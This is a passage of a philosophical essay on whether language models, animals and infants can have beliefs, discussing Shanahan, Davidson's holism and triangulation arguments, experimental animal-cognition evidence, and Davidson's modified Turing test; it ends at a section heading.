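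Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when a person talks with a language model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people bear responsibility for what follows, and the output counts as a reason or as evidence only if people treat it as one. He draws on both Wittgenstein and Brandom's account of scorekeeping. He holds that this remains true however capable the model becomes, because it concerns the model's position rather than its abilities. Similarly, a clerk who knows the law as well as any judge still cannot sentence anyone. He therefore thinks that no behavioural evidence could show that a model had the required position, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

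A toddler is in much the same position as Fenoglio's language model. Her parents correct her words, answer for what she breaks, and decide whether a sound she makes counts as a request. But she believes that her ball is under the sofa, and looks for it there. Fenoglio's conditions may show that she is not yet a full participant in conversation, but they don't show that she has no beliefs. If they were used as a standard for having beliefs, they would also exclude Wittgenstein's dog, which would make them stricter than Wittgenstein's own standard. Fenoglio could reply that he is explaining what gives words their standing in conversation, and that the dog's belief does not depend on words. The form-of-life argument would then need a further reason why a model, unlike the dog, could have beliefs only through its words. The most plausible reason is that a simple chatbot only produces words.

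Machines might also develop practices of their own. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that began without a language and developed signals while learning to do tasks together. According to the paper, these signals meet the criteria for a language-game, because the agents use them regularly and in a joint activity, with public standards of correctness. Fenoglio discusses a different experiment, in which conventions arose among language models, and regards such conventions as stable patterns that become norms only when people treat them as norms. It would help to know how the agents in the 2026 paper respond to a wrong signal. If they merely send it less often after failing at the task, they may only have acquired a habit. It would be harder to deny that they were following a rule if the others objected to the signal and the sender withdrew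 it.

#### Could the words ever apply?

The argument concludes that words such as "believe" have no application to a language model. Its comparison with coloured numbers suggests that they never will, but the argument does not establish that, because engineers keep changing what machines do, while nothing could give the number three a colour. Penco reports an objection that Casey raised in 1988 to a similar argument. Suppose we can say that something thinks only if it is a human being or sufficiently like one, and that machines are not sufficiently like one. It follows that we can't say that the machines we have think. To rule this out for all future machines, we would also need to show that no machine could ever be sufficiently like a human being, which is hard to establish in advance. "Sufficiently like" is also vague, so even the verdict on present machines is open to debate.

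### Shanahan on the word "belief"

Soon after ChatGPT's release, *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan 2022) warned against careless use of "knows", "believes" and "thinks". In Shanahan's example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and then asks a chatbot. Both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice wants to know, and he could look at a map or ask someone else. The bare model at the core of the chatbot only predicts likely next words, and knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If it were, Shanahan points out, someone who knew that "little" follows "twinkle, twinkle" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

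Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a chatbot as a whole has beliefs, so he does not apply this point to the whole system and rejects the comparison with coloured numbers. He answers that a simple chatbot does not have beliefs, because it cannot check its words against the world and revise them, and so cannot take a full part in what he calls the human language-game of truth.

In his later note on the paper, Shanahan explains that by saying language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that it is not always appropriate to use "belief" of them where it would be appropriate of a person who said the same thing. He was not making a claim about what language models are. As an example of the kind of situation where he thinks the word fits, he describes someone asking whether a pot is full and another person walking over, looking in and reporting back. A simple chatbot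 cannot do this, but the need for caution lessens as a system gains the ability to take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot.

Shanahan (2024) extends the point to intentions in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*. An assistant that plans and makes a purchase may only be playing the part of a helper, but it buys real goods. In this narrow context, he sees little difference between playing the part and having the intention. He still denies that the assistant has needs or desires of its own.

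His approach gives different results for different systems. A system that writes a program, runs it and withdraws its earlier claim about the cause when a test fails does roughly what the person at the pot does, though in a narrow setting. The error message it receives is only text, but that text depends on the program, much as a thermometer reading depends on a patient's temperature. Because of that dependence, a nurse can learn from the reading that her patient has a fever.

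Such connections can also be unreliable. In 2022 Shanahan worried that a system might describe a picture as showing a dog because there was a kennel in it. We can test for this by showing the system pictures of kennels without dogs. If it still reports dogs, its behaviour gives us a reason to withhold the word "believes" that doesn't depend on a general argument about forms of life.

### If people come to say that chatbots believe things

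People already talk this way. Shanahan observes that if someone says the thermostat thinks it is too cold, nobody expects to be able to discuss the weather with it. But if someone says ChatGPT thinks Carlos Alcaraz is the Wimbledon champion, we expect to be able to go on talking to it about tennis. If in twenty years almost everyone talks about chatbots' beliefs without hesitation, it seems that a philosopher who explains the meaning of words by their use would have to accept this.

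One answer is that she would, because there is no higher authority than the practice of the people who use the words. The question of whether octopuses are sentient was settled this way, without anyone having to enter an octopus's mind. The UK Parliament recognised them as sentient in law in 2022, after a review of the scientific evidence, and divers had also described what it was like to spend time with them. Shanahan expects a similar "society-wide conversation" about artificial systems, and he holds that if it ends in agreement, there is nothing more to the truth than that. He cites Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1964 that whether robots are conscious calls for a decision about whether to treat them as members of our linguistic community. Shanahan and Putnam were writing about consciousness, but *Analysing the case for ChatGPT's Intentionality* takes a similar view of belief and intention,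 and concludes that the rules for these words could develop to include machines.

The other answer is that she need not accept it, because a change in what people say is not always a change in the rules for a word. In §241 Wittgenstein says that the agreement on which language depends is agreement in form of life, not in opinions. If nine out of ten people in a survey said that chatbots have beliefs, they would be expressing an opinion, and they could be wrong by their own standards. An audience that takes an actor's groans for real pain is wrong in this way, and will admit it when the actor gets up and bows. Similarly, if people stopped talking about a chatbot's beliefs once they understood how it worked, we could say that they had been mistaken.

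A word can also change its meaning. "Computer" used to be a job title, and calling a machine a computer did not show that it did everything human computers had done. If "believes" changes in the same way, sentences about what chatbots believe may become true without answering the question people ask now. Shanahan warns that a community that called disembodied systems conscious might have bent its language "out of shape". But he later suggests that talk of minds without bodies may not be so far from ordinary language, because people in every culture have talked about ghosts, angels and gods.

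To decide which answer fits a particular case, we have to look at how people use the sentence. Suppose a man says that his chatbot believes the shop closes at six. He may expect it to plan his trip for five, to say where it got the closing time, and to change the plan if the shop's website lists the closing time as four. If it does these things reliably, and he still relies on it in this way after learning how it works, then he is using "believes" in much the same way as when he talks about his wife, and the strict Wittgensteinian has little reason left to object. But suppose the chatbot says six in one reply and eight in the next, and he accepts this, though he would never accept it from his wife. Then he is using "believes" more loosely of the chatbot than of her, and the strict Wittgensteinian has no reason to change her mind.

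## Davidson's argument that belief requires language

Malcolm was willing to say that his barking dog thought the cat had gone up the oak. Davidson retells the story in "Rational Animals" (1982) and asks what else the dog would have to believe for this to be true. He argues that to have a belief about a tree, the dog would need many other beliefs about trees, such as that they have leaves, grow roots and do not fly. Couto (2022) points out that Davidson gives no fixed list of these beliefs. But if the dog had no beliefs of this kind, we would have no reason to call the dog's belief a belief about a tree.

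### The argument from holism

Davidson's point about trees is an instance of holism, the thesis that an attitude has its content only through its relations to many other attitudes. His argument from holism runs:

1. A creature has a belief only if it has many other beliefs related to it.
2. Only speech could show that a creature has those other beliefs.
3. So we are not justified in attributing any belief to a creature that does not speak.

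In "What Thought Requires" (2001), Davidson describes how speech could reveal connections between beliefs. Suppose a stranger assents to a sentence that seems to mean "It rained in Spain and we all got wet". If she also assents to each half, and does the same with other sentences built this way, her interpreter has probably found her word for "and". Or suppose a child looks at a bull and says "That's a cow". She may be mistaken, or she may use "cow" for cattle of both sexes, and her teacher can't tell which from this one sentence. But once she has learned to say "That's an udder", he can find out whether udders affect what she calls a cow.

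An interpreter cannot use these tests on a dog, but a dog's behaviour also bears on what he believes about trees. He runs round a tree, not into it, and he may wait under a tree that a cat has climbed but not beside a hedge that a cat has run through. This is some evidence that he takes trees to be solid and expects cats to stay up them for a while. It is no evidence that he has beliefs about roots, but a child of two who says that the cat is up the tree may have no beliefs about roots either.

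A dog's beliefs might also form a much smaller network than ours. According to Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, we can often make "patchy sense" of what animals do and correctly attribute reasons to them, even if those reasons are bound to certain contexts. A dog might combine what he knows about cats and trees when hunting, but be unable to use that knowledge for anything else. Holism alone does not rule this out, because it does not require a network to be any particular size.

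Davidson sets a high standard for thought. He notes that a horse can tell men from other animals, but says we would deny that someone had the concept of a man if she didn't know that fathers are men. He also thinks that thought needs a certain logical structure. If a language had a limited stock of names and predicates, which its speakers could combine only with words such as "and" and "not", we could list the conditions under which each simple sentence is true without ever matching a name to an object. Davidson therefore sees no compelling reason to say that these speakers think about objects. For that, they would need something that functions like pronouns, as in "if a cat climbs a tree, it stays there". This may be right about general thoughts, but it is less clear why a dog would need general thoughts about cats to keep track of one cat behind one tree.

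Holism also makes it hard to say exactly what the dog believes, because our words bring in connections that his beliefs may lack. In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig (2011) answers this with Davidson's own comparison between attributing beliefs and measuring temperature. We can give the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit because we choose the zero and the unit. Similarly, several descriptions of the dog's belief may be equally good because our concepts are richer than his. This need not mean that the dog has no belief, just as having two scales doesn't mean that there is no temperature to measure.

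Davidson thought the important question was whether animals have concepts at all, not whether their concepts are simpler than ours. He based his answer on the idea of error rather than on holism.

### Belief, surprise and error

Davidson's main argument appears briefly in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and more fully in "Rational Animals". With its steps spelled out, it runs:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitude has beliefs.
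2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has the concept of objective truth, and so understands that a belief can be false.
4. Only a creature that communicates with others in language can have the concept of objective truth.
5. So a creature that has any propositional attitude has language.

It is fairly easy to accept that wanting or intending something requires some beliefs, and that understanding what a belief is requires understanding that beliefs can be false. Most critics attack the claim that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, or the claim that only communication can supply the concept of truth.

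Davidson uses an example to argue that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. He believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find that there isn't. Surprise in his sense, unlike merely being startled, involves coming to believe that an earlier belief was false, so anyone capable of it has beliefs about beliefs. He also held that having any beliefs requires having a stock of them, and that anyone with such a stock is open to surprise. If these claims are right, every believer has the concept of belief.

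Davidson also argues that to have a concept, a creature must itself be able to recognise that it has got something wrong. Suppose an experimenter trains an octopus to respond to the letter V in one way and to W in another, and the octopus then gives the W response to a V. We would call this a mistake, but Davidson replies that only we are classing the letters in this way. Whatever the octopus does fits some rule or other, so its behaviour gives us no reason to say that it misapplied our concept rather than reacted to shapes in its own way.

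But a creature can correct a mistake without thinking about its own beliefs. In an example of Ludwig's, someone sees what he takes to be a man on a hillside, walks closer and finds a small withered tree. He can't keep believing that a man was standing there, because he also believes that men don't turn into trees and that two things can't be in the same place at once. To reach the right conclusion, he needs thoughts about men, trees and places, but he doesn't need to think about having believed something. If he has the concept of belief, he can add that his earlier belief was false. Davidson would have to show that nobody could make the correction without being able to add this, and the coin example does not show it.

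### Three readings of "the concept of belief"

Roskies argues that Davidson's argument seems to work only because "the concept of belief" can mean different things. On the most demanding reading, having the concept requires understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Psychologists usually test this by telling a story in which a child puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, and someone else moves the toy to a box, then asking where the child in the story will look for it. Most children under about four say the box, although they have been talking for about two years and say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". If they have beliefs but lack the concept of belief, then belief does not require the concept.

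Some psychologists think that the story test is too hard for young children, and that infants already understand false beliefs. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, showed 56 infants a woman hiding a toy in one of two boxes. For some infants, the toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. These infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy now was, as if they had expected her to reach where she had left it. If 15-month-olds have the concept of belief, having it does not require much language. So Roskies concludes that, on this reading, Davidson's argument fails whichever psychologists are right.

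Other researchers have had trouble repeating results of this kind. Kulke and colleagues (2018), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, repeated four well-known experiments that measure where people look just before someone acts. Only one reliably gave the original result, and it stopped doing so when they removed flaws from its design. Onishi and Baillargeon used a different measure, but attempts to repeat their experiment have also had mixed results. A Davidsonian could therefore reply to Roskies's dilemma that infants may not understand false beliefs, while two-year-olds may understand them but fail the story test because it makes other demands on them. The concept of belief would then arrive with language, as Davidson's argument requires. To defend this reply, a Davidsonian would need evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs.

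There is also evidence from apes. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while the animals watched films. In one film, a man watched someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the costumed figure left the scene, and the man came back to look for him. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack before the man acted, 20 looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the figure was. In a second film, about a hidden object, 17 of 22 apes looked first where the man would expect it to be. The first result could fairly easily be due to chance, but the second is less likely to be.

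A simpler explanation is that apes expect a person to go where that person last saw something, without having any idea of what the person believes. Kano and colleagues (2019) tested this with barriers that looked solid from a distance. Some apes had learned up close that they could see through their barrier, and others had learned that they couldn't. When the apes later watched a man behind such a barrier, only those whose barrier had been solid looked where a man who could not see would go. They had apparently used their own experience to work out what he could see. A Davidsonian can accept this and still point out that predicting where a man will go is not the same as judging that he is wrong. But then it is hard to say what an ape would have to do, short of speaking, to show that it had made that judgement.

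On the least demanding reading, having the concept of belief only requires understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks this is what Davidson meant, because he treats surprise as a sign of having the concept. But infants seem capable of surprise. In an experiment by Karen Wynn (1992), five-month-olds saw two toys disappear behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys have responded similarly to unexpected outcomes. Roskies suggests that an infant could do this without language, by forming an image of what is behind the screen and comparing it with what she then sees, provided she trusts what she sees over the image.

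A Davidsonian can object that looking longer shows only that something did not match the infant's expectation, not that the infant came to believe an earlier belief was false. A smoke detector responds to a change without being surprised. This is a fair point about the word "surprise", but it makes Davidson's argument harder to defend. If surprise requires a belief about a belief, he cannot simply assume that every believer can be surprised. Ludwig's man on the hillside, for example, changes his mind without needing such a belief.

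Roskies also considers an intermediate reading, on which having the concept of belief involves attributing mental states to oneself and others. Some primates do this to an extent. A low-ranking animal will go for food if a dominant one can't see it, which suggests that it can tell what the dominant animal sees. Attributing beliefs in particular may be harder, and Roskies grants that it may require language. But then Davidson would need to show that a creature can't have beliefs without attributing them to others, and she finds no good argument for this. Thinking about one's own beliefs seems to depend on already having some.

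The commentary published with Roskies's paper largely agrees with her. It argues that we need the concept of belief to recognise that we have beliefs, or to attribute them to ourselves, but not to believe something. It also raises and rejects another defence of the claim that the concept of belief requires language, which is that all concepts do, because some theories allow that infants and animals have concepts. Using this defence would also weaken Davidson's case, since his argument is meant to explain why the ability to sort things, which animals clearly have, falls short of having concepts.

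### The lion, the gazelle and the second observer

Even if a believer needs the idea of error, Davidson still has to show that only communication could supply it. In "Rational Animals" he admits that he has no proof of this and offers a comparison instead. If he were bolted to the ground, he says, he could tell in which direction an object lay but not how far away it was. If he could walk a known distance and look again, he could use the two angles to work out how far away it was. He suggests that we get the idea of an objective world in a similar way, from a second view of it, and that another person supplies that view.

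Davidson uses the term triangulation for a situation in which two creatures react to the same object and to each other's reactions. In his example, two people spot a lion, and each sees the other hide behind a tree. After this has happened a few times, one of them may hide when he sees the other hide, even if he has not seen the lion. One day they both see the same lion, but the light is poor or a tree is in the way, and one of them reacts as he would to a gazelle. His reaction no longer matches what the other person does, or what he himself did when he saw lions before. If he were alone, according to Davidson, nothing could make this a mistake about lions instead of another way of reacting. With a second person there, he can check his reaction against the other person's.

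Davidson also uses triangulation to explain what a thought is about. When a man sees a lion, the lion causes his reaction, but so do the light travelling from the lion and the activity in his eyes. Anyone who holds that his thought is about its cause must specify which cause. In *Externalisms*, Davidson gives the example of watching a lioness chase a gazelle. If she hunts alone, he has to decide for himself that she is responding to the gazelle. If two lionesses chase it together, the gazelle is the nearest thing that affects both, since different light enters each one's eyes. If they cooperate to corner it, each also watches how the other responds.

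But he does not think this is enough for thought. Suppose one lioness reacts differently from the other. We could say she has made a mistake, or just that she has a different habit, and nothing in the hunt shows that the lionesses themselves can tell the difference. Adding more animals would not help. Sunflowers in a field all turn towards the sun, but a flower that turned the other way would not have broken a rule. Davidson also describes an African bird that leads people to beehives and corrects their course if they go the wrong way, so that it can share the honey. He finds this amazing, but sees no reason to suppose the bird has any idea of failing at what it intends to do. A creature also needs a network of related concepts to have any one concept, and having a partner does not provide that network.

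Davidson therefore holds that triangulation is necessary but not sufficient for thought. The creatures lack linguistic communication, through which each could learn what the other takes to be true. He admits that this answer is "not very helpful", because creatures that communicate in language already think.

### Whether triangulating creatures must already think

His admission invites the charge that the account is circular. Watching each other chase a gazelle does not give the lionesses the idea of error if they have no thoughts, and if they can discuss the gazelle, they already have that idea. Roskies makes a related point about the second observer. To use another person's reactions as a check on my own, I must already take her to be part of the world outside my mind, but triangulation was supposed to provide the idea of such a world.

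Davidson replies that he never set out to build thought from simpler parts, and he doubts that anyone could. He takes a similar approach to describing a child learning her first words. At first, she only learns to associate the sound "table" with tables. She can't yet doubt whether the word applies to something, because the first things her teacher points to give the word its meaning for her. Later, when her use of the word differs from her teacher's, it becomes possible to think that one of them is wrong. Davidson says we probably can't explain how she comes to have that idea.

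That is a reasonable thing to say about how thought begins, but Davidson's argument needs more. If we can't say how a child comes to grasp the idea of error, it is hard to be sure that she could only have done so by communicating. Ludwig thinks this is the main gap in the argument. The man who mistook a tree for a man had two views of the hillside, one from far away and one from close up, and he compared them without anyone's help. Ludwig adds that even if a second thinker were needed, we would still have to know that we can recognise her as a thinker only by sharing a language with her. Most people think they recognise a dog's mistake when he barks up the wrong tree. Davidson can't reply that the dog has no thoughts that could be mistaken, because that is what he is trying to prove.

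Ludwig also questions whether Davidson's argument requires anyone to actually communicate. We normally judge whether someone has a concept by what she can do with it, regardless of how she acquired it. A person who had never met anyone else, but who could talk to others if they appeared, might therefore already have the concept of truth. If so, Davidson has shown at most that a thinker must be able to use language.

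Using a second observer to settle what a thought is about also has problems. Suppose two people on a sofa gasp at the same moment in a television programme. The picture on the screen caused both gasps, but so did the signal in the cable and the events that the camera recorded. Choosing the nearest shared cause does not help, because that is the light just in front of the screen, and they are not thinking about the light. So we still have to choose among many causes, as we did with one observer.

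Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, considers a defence by Claudine Verheggen, who thinks that critics are wrong to treat the two jobs of triangulation separately. On her account, people who communicate settle what they are thinking about partly by recognising that they are responding to the same thing, which they can do only if they already understand that they might be wrong. They therefore acquire the idea of error and thoughts with definite content together. On this view, the man on the hillside is no longer a counterexample, because if he had never communicated with anyone, his thoughts would have had no definite content.

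This is a better argument, but Ludwig points out that it depends on the assumption that something we could identify independently fixes what a thought is about. In defending this assumption, Davidson starts from the fact that words have public meanings, so other people must be able to work out what a speaker means from what they can observe. To extend this conclusion to thoughts, he needs to assume that attributing thoughts is inseparable from interpreting speech. Someone who believes that animals think will deny this, so Davidson can't use it as a premise against her. Ludwig also reports Verheggen's view that an animal hunting with others is no better off than one on its own, since a solitary animal can look at something twice, or both see and touch it, and compare the results.

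Gauker (2026) holds that basic communication can rest on imagistic cognition and needs no theory of meaning. If so, creatures might communicate before they have any propositional attitudes, and so avoid the circle. But this would also help Davidson's critics, because an animal might use images to discover its mistakes without communicating, as Roskies suggests infants do.

### Changing one's mind without words

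According to Davidson, someone who has a grasp of truth, unlike someone who merely follows the crowd, will show it in her behaviour by being willing to change her mind because a different view fits better with further observations. He assumes that this willingness will be evident in what she says, but a creature that does not speak could also change its mind for this reason.

Schleihauf and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested small groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each chimpanzee received evidence about which of two boxes contained food, and chose one. It then received evidence for the other box and could choose again. Some of the evidence was strong, such as seeing the food, and some was weak, such as hearing something rattle. The chimpanzees tended to change their choice when the new evidence was stronger and to keep it when it was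 weaker. In a later experiment, they also took account of discoveries that undermined their evidence, such as finding that a stone had made the rattling noise.

Finding the stone removes a reason for thinking that the food is in that box, but doesn't show the chimpanzee where the food is. A simple habit of going where the latest signal came from would therefore not produce this response. The researchers conclude that the chimpanzees were weighing their evidence. A Davidsonian can reply that a system could give each signal a strength, and reduce it when the signal proved unreliable, without having any idea of truth. Davidson makes a similar point about flies, which steer with great accuracy by combining information from their eyes and from small organs behind their wings, without any thought. But a fly does not discover that a signal was misleading and give up a choice based on it. If a person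 did this, we would count it as evidence that she could tell a good reason from a bad one, even if she said nothing. A Davidsonian needs some reason besides the chimpanzee's lack of language to deny that the same behavior is evidence in its case.

People who lose their language late in life present a different problem. Varley and Siegal (2000) studied a man with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. He could no longer understand or produce sentences, but he solved problems about causes and passed tests of understanding false beliefs, which the researchers gave him using very few words. Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men who couldn't reliably tell from a sentence whether a man had killed a lion or a lion had killed a man. The men could still do sums in which the order of the numbers mattered, including sums with brackets.

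These cases are good evidence that people can reason without forming sentences in their heads. They are much weaker evidence against Davidson, who never said that we think in words. All of these men had spoken normally for decades, and if talking with others gave them the concept of truth, they might well have kept it after losing the ability to talk. Ludwig's point that having a concept depends on what one can do now, and not on one's past, challenges this reply. If history does not matter, Davidson has to explain why someone who can no longer communicate still has beliefs, while a creature with the same abilities that never could communicate has none. Davidson did think that history matters, since he took meaning to depend on past dealings with other people and with objects. Evidence from aphasia can't settle that disagreement, which would take a person who had never had a language but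 could do what these men do.

### Whether thought without language could be confirmed

On Couto's reading, Davidson's claim is only about what we could confirm, so critics who produce evidence of animal thought have misunderstood him. She quotes his 1974 statement that there is a "principled, and not merely a practical, obstacle" to establishing that a creature has certain beliefs if we can't tell what its words mean. One of his examples is the belief that there is a largest prime number. He finds it absurd to try to learn, without asking, whether someone believes this, because we would have no idea how to begin.

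This is convincing about prime numbers. But the passage concerns beliefs that are detailed, general or abstract, and the belief that there is a cat in a tree is none of these. Couto therefore needs a broader argument, which she illustrates with vervet monkeys. They give different calls for eagles, snakes and other dangers. Young monkeys often give the wrong call, and adults appear to correct them. She argues that however long we watched, we could not tell whether the adults had noticed a mistake or were only adjusting their own behaviour. Davidson similarly compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bath so that it doesn't overflow. The training changes what the child or dog does without teaching them that their earlier behaviour was incorrect.

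Watching the monkeys may never settle the matter, but researchers also run experiments. By showing chimpanzees that a stone had made the noise, for example, Schleihauf and colleagues could test whether the animals respond to reasons or only follow the latest signal. No single experiment rules out every simpler explanation, but that is also true of most things we know about human minds. Roskies compares such evidence to a rash, which can be good evidence of Lyme disease even though some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes. Couto is right that we can't confirm that animals think if confirmation has to be conclusive, but by that standard we can't confirm much about anyone. The experiments on apes already provide some ordinary evidence that they do.

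Davidson's later writing is also hard to reconcile with Couto's reading. In "What Thought Requires" he says that a creature that can't entertain the thought that it may be wrong "has no concepts, no thoughts", which is a claim about the creature rather than about what we can find out. He had a general reason for moving from the second kind of claim to the first. As Ludwig notes, he believed that what nobody could work out from all the relevant evidence can't be part of what a speaker means. If the same is true of thoughts, then a creature has no thoughts that nobody could ever confirm. But he said this about meaning, and he could extend it to thought only by assuming that thought depends on language. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept that the meanings of words are public and still hold that Malcolm's dog believes the cat is in the oak, whether or not anyone can prove it.

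## Davidson's test for whether a machine thinks

Davidson thought we cannot find out what a dog believes, if it believes anything, because it cannot answer questions. A computer that replies in English looks like an easier case. Davidson discussed such a computer in two 1990 essays, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation". He thought the way to find out whether it thinks is to interpret it, as we interpret a foreigner to find out what they think.

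### Radical interpretation

Radical interpretation means working out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, without knowing either in advance, from the speaker's behaviour and circumstances. Davidson adapted the idea from his mentor W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an untranslated language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past.

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Davidson's interpreter starts by noting which sentences people hold true, and in what circumstances. She can often tell that a man holds a sentence true before she knows what it means, for instance because he nods when she repeats it. She might note that he held "Gavagai!" true at noon on Saturday, when he could see a rabbit. After many such observations, she concludes that speakers of his language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She takes this as evidence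 that "Gavagai!" is true if and only if the speaker can see a rabbit at the time. Davidson uses statements of a sentence's truth conditions, like this one, in place of statements about its meaning.

People sometimes hold false sentences true, so an interpreter needs an assumption to get from what they hold true to what is true. Suppose the man says "Gavagai!" when there is only a brown sack in the grass. He may have mistaken the sack for a rabbit, or his word may cover sacks too. The interpreter could work out what he believed if she knew what the word meant, or the reverse, but at the start she knows neither.

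She starts with the principle of charity, assuming that the man believes what she would believe in his place, especially about plain things in front of them both. When a rabbit is sitting in full view, she assumes he believes it is there, and from this she infers what "Gavagai!" probably means. She can then use the meaning to discover beliefs of his that she doesn't share. If he walks up to the sack and shakes his head when she repeats the word, he had probably mistaken the sack for a rabbit.

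Charity also requires her to find his beliefs largely consistent. Davidson says that if we are certain a woman believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and we take another of her remarks to mean that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misinterpreted her. He thinks interpreters have no choice about applying the principle, because we identify beliefs by their relations to one another, and something that broke all of these relations would not be a set of beliefs. Despite its name, the principle has nothing to do with being generous about other people's opinions. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) uses a similar principle in a computer-assisted method for putting arguments into logical form. The method assumes that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and rejects any version in which the conclusion doesn't follow.

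The interpreter also has to make sense of the language as a whole. Because snow is white and grass is green, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is, strictly speaking, true if and only if grass is green. But an interpreter who built her theory on this would have to connect "Schnee" with grass, and she would misinterpret a German who pointed at snow and said "Das ist Schnee".

### Why typed answers are not enough

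In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and has to say which is the woman. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes. Davidson thought Turing was probably right, but doubted that fooling an interrogator would show that the computer was thinking.

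Davidson sympathised with Turing's wish to hide the computer's appearance. He says that if he found out his best friend had hatched from an egg, he would probably go on believing that his friend could think. But he wanted to change Turing's test in two ways.

Davidson's first change is to leave out the woman, so that the interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it thinks. He makes this change because a computer might win the original game by using tricks, and even a pebble wired up to give no reply might do quite well, since the interrogator could take it for an especially defiant woman. Something might also think even though nobody would mistake it for a person.

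Suppose the object replies in good English and its answers fit the questions. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that someone's knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible, but that knowledge may be the programmer's. A programmer who understands English could connect words with other words so that the machine produces sensible replies. The replies would then have a meaning without the machine meaning anything by them.

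To find out whether the machine means something by its words, the interrogator needs to know how they are connected with things. Quine's linguist could see the rabbit when he heard "Gavagai!", but Turing's interrogator has only the words. Davidson therefore complains that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", unlike the critics who had accused Turing of behaviourism because he relied on outward evidence.

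His second change is therefore to bring the machine into the open, where the interrogator can watch it respond to things they can both perceive. This makes its body important after all, because it has to respond to many of the same features of the world as we do, in ways we can notice. Davidson does not say exactly how much like a person it must be. He points out that blind people perceive the same things as sighted people, and he thinks thought is a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

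Davidson argues that examining the program would not tell us what a machine thinks, because a program specifies which marks the machine will produce when it receives other marks, but not what any of the marks are about. Even someone who copied a person molecule by molecule could know everything about the copy's physics and have no idea what it was thinking. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this approach with David Lewis's. Davidson's interpreter works out beliefs, desires and meanings from the facts about behaviour, while Lewis's may use all the physical facts, including those about internal mechanisms. Lewis's interpreter can therefore use what researchers find inside a neural network. A Davidsonian can welcome their findings too, but will point out that a pattern of activity that goes with the word "dog" is about dogs only if the word is.

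### Cogs, Swampman and the need for a history

Suppose the interrogator can now see the machine and its surroundings. It produces "That's a dog" when a dog walks past, and as far as he can tell, it uses all its other words as he does. For Davidson, this still doesn't show that the machine thinks. He imagines a man who has never met a dog but has met many "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this man sees his first dog, he says "That's a dog", just as we would. But he learned the word from cogs, so for him it applies to cogs, and he is mistaken. His present use of the word would not reveal the mistake.

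Davidson took this argument from Hilary Putnam and applied it to machines. A manufacturer could fit a computer with sensors and a program that make it produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. Someone who knew about dogs must have contributed to the design. But if the computer has never encountered a dog, Davidson denies that it can use the word to mean dogs, and he sees no reason to think that it means anything else by it.

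We don't usually need to look into people's pasts, because we know roughly how people learn words. With a machine, someone has to tell us its history, or we have to watch it long enough to see it acquire one. Davidson admits that he can't say exactly what kind of history each kind of thought requires, and he relies on examples. Nobody born after the American Civil War can remember it, however much they have heard about it, and you don't know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with.

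In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson asks what we could take away from a person and still have something that thinks. He concludes that neither its origin nor its material matters. Silicon or reconstituted orange juice would do if it could work in the same way as the stuff we are made of. Since a person is a physical object, he sees no reason in principle why people could not build an object that thinks, hopes and intends.

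But Davidson thinks that a thinker needs a past. He imagines lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical replica of him, which philosophers call Swampman. Swampman seems to recognise Davidson's friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson says that it has no thoughts because it has never had any dealings with the people and things it seems to be talking about, not because lightning made it.

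This is hard to combine with radical interpretation. An interpreter who met Swampman an hour after the lightning could go through all the usual steps. Swampman would say "dog" when dogs went by, take it back when he was wrong, and have opinions that fitted together. Davidson also agrees with Turing that the only test for thought is whether a human interpreter can make sense of the candidate. He can avoid a contradiction by making a candidate's past part of the evidence an interpreter needs. But then Swampman would gradually acquire thoughts over the following weeks, as he met dogs and talked to friends, even though he might behave just as he would have on the first day. It is hard to see what he would have gained. Interpretationists who drop the history requirement don't have this problem.

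### What the flight computer lacks

Davidson also asks what we would have to add to a computer to make it think. His example is a computer from which we can learn that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30 a.m. The computer doesn't know this, he says, because it knows nothing about flights, Turin or the days of the week. A programmer could easily add facts about these things, but by Davidson's holism the computer would need much of the basic information that people have in order to have even one belief. Until then, we can say the information is represented in the computer, but we can't interpret the computer as having it.

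Language models have changed this part of the argument more than any other. A good model can explain what a flight is, find Turin on a described route, and work out when a passenger who missed the Tuesday flight could catch the next one. If its answers are coherent across enough subjects, it has the kind of network that the timetable computer lacked. Someone who wants to use Davidson's essays to deny that it has beliefs must then rely mainly on its history.

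### The word "dog" in three systems

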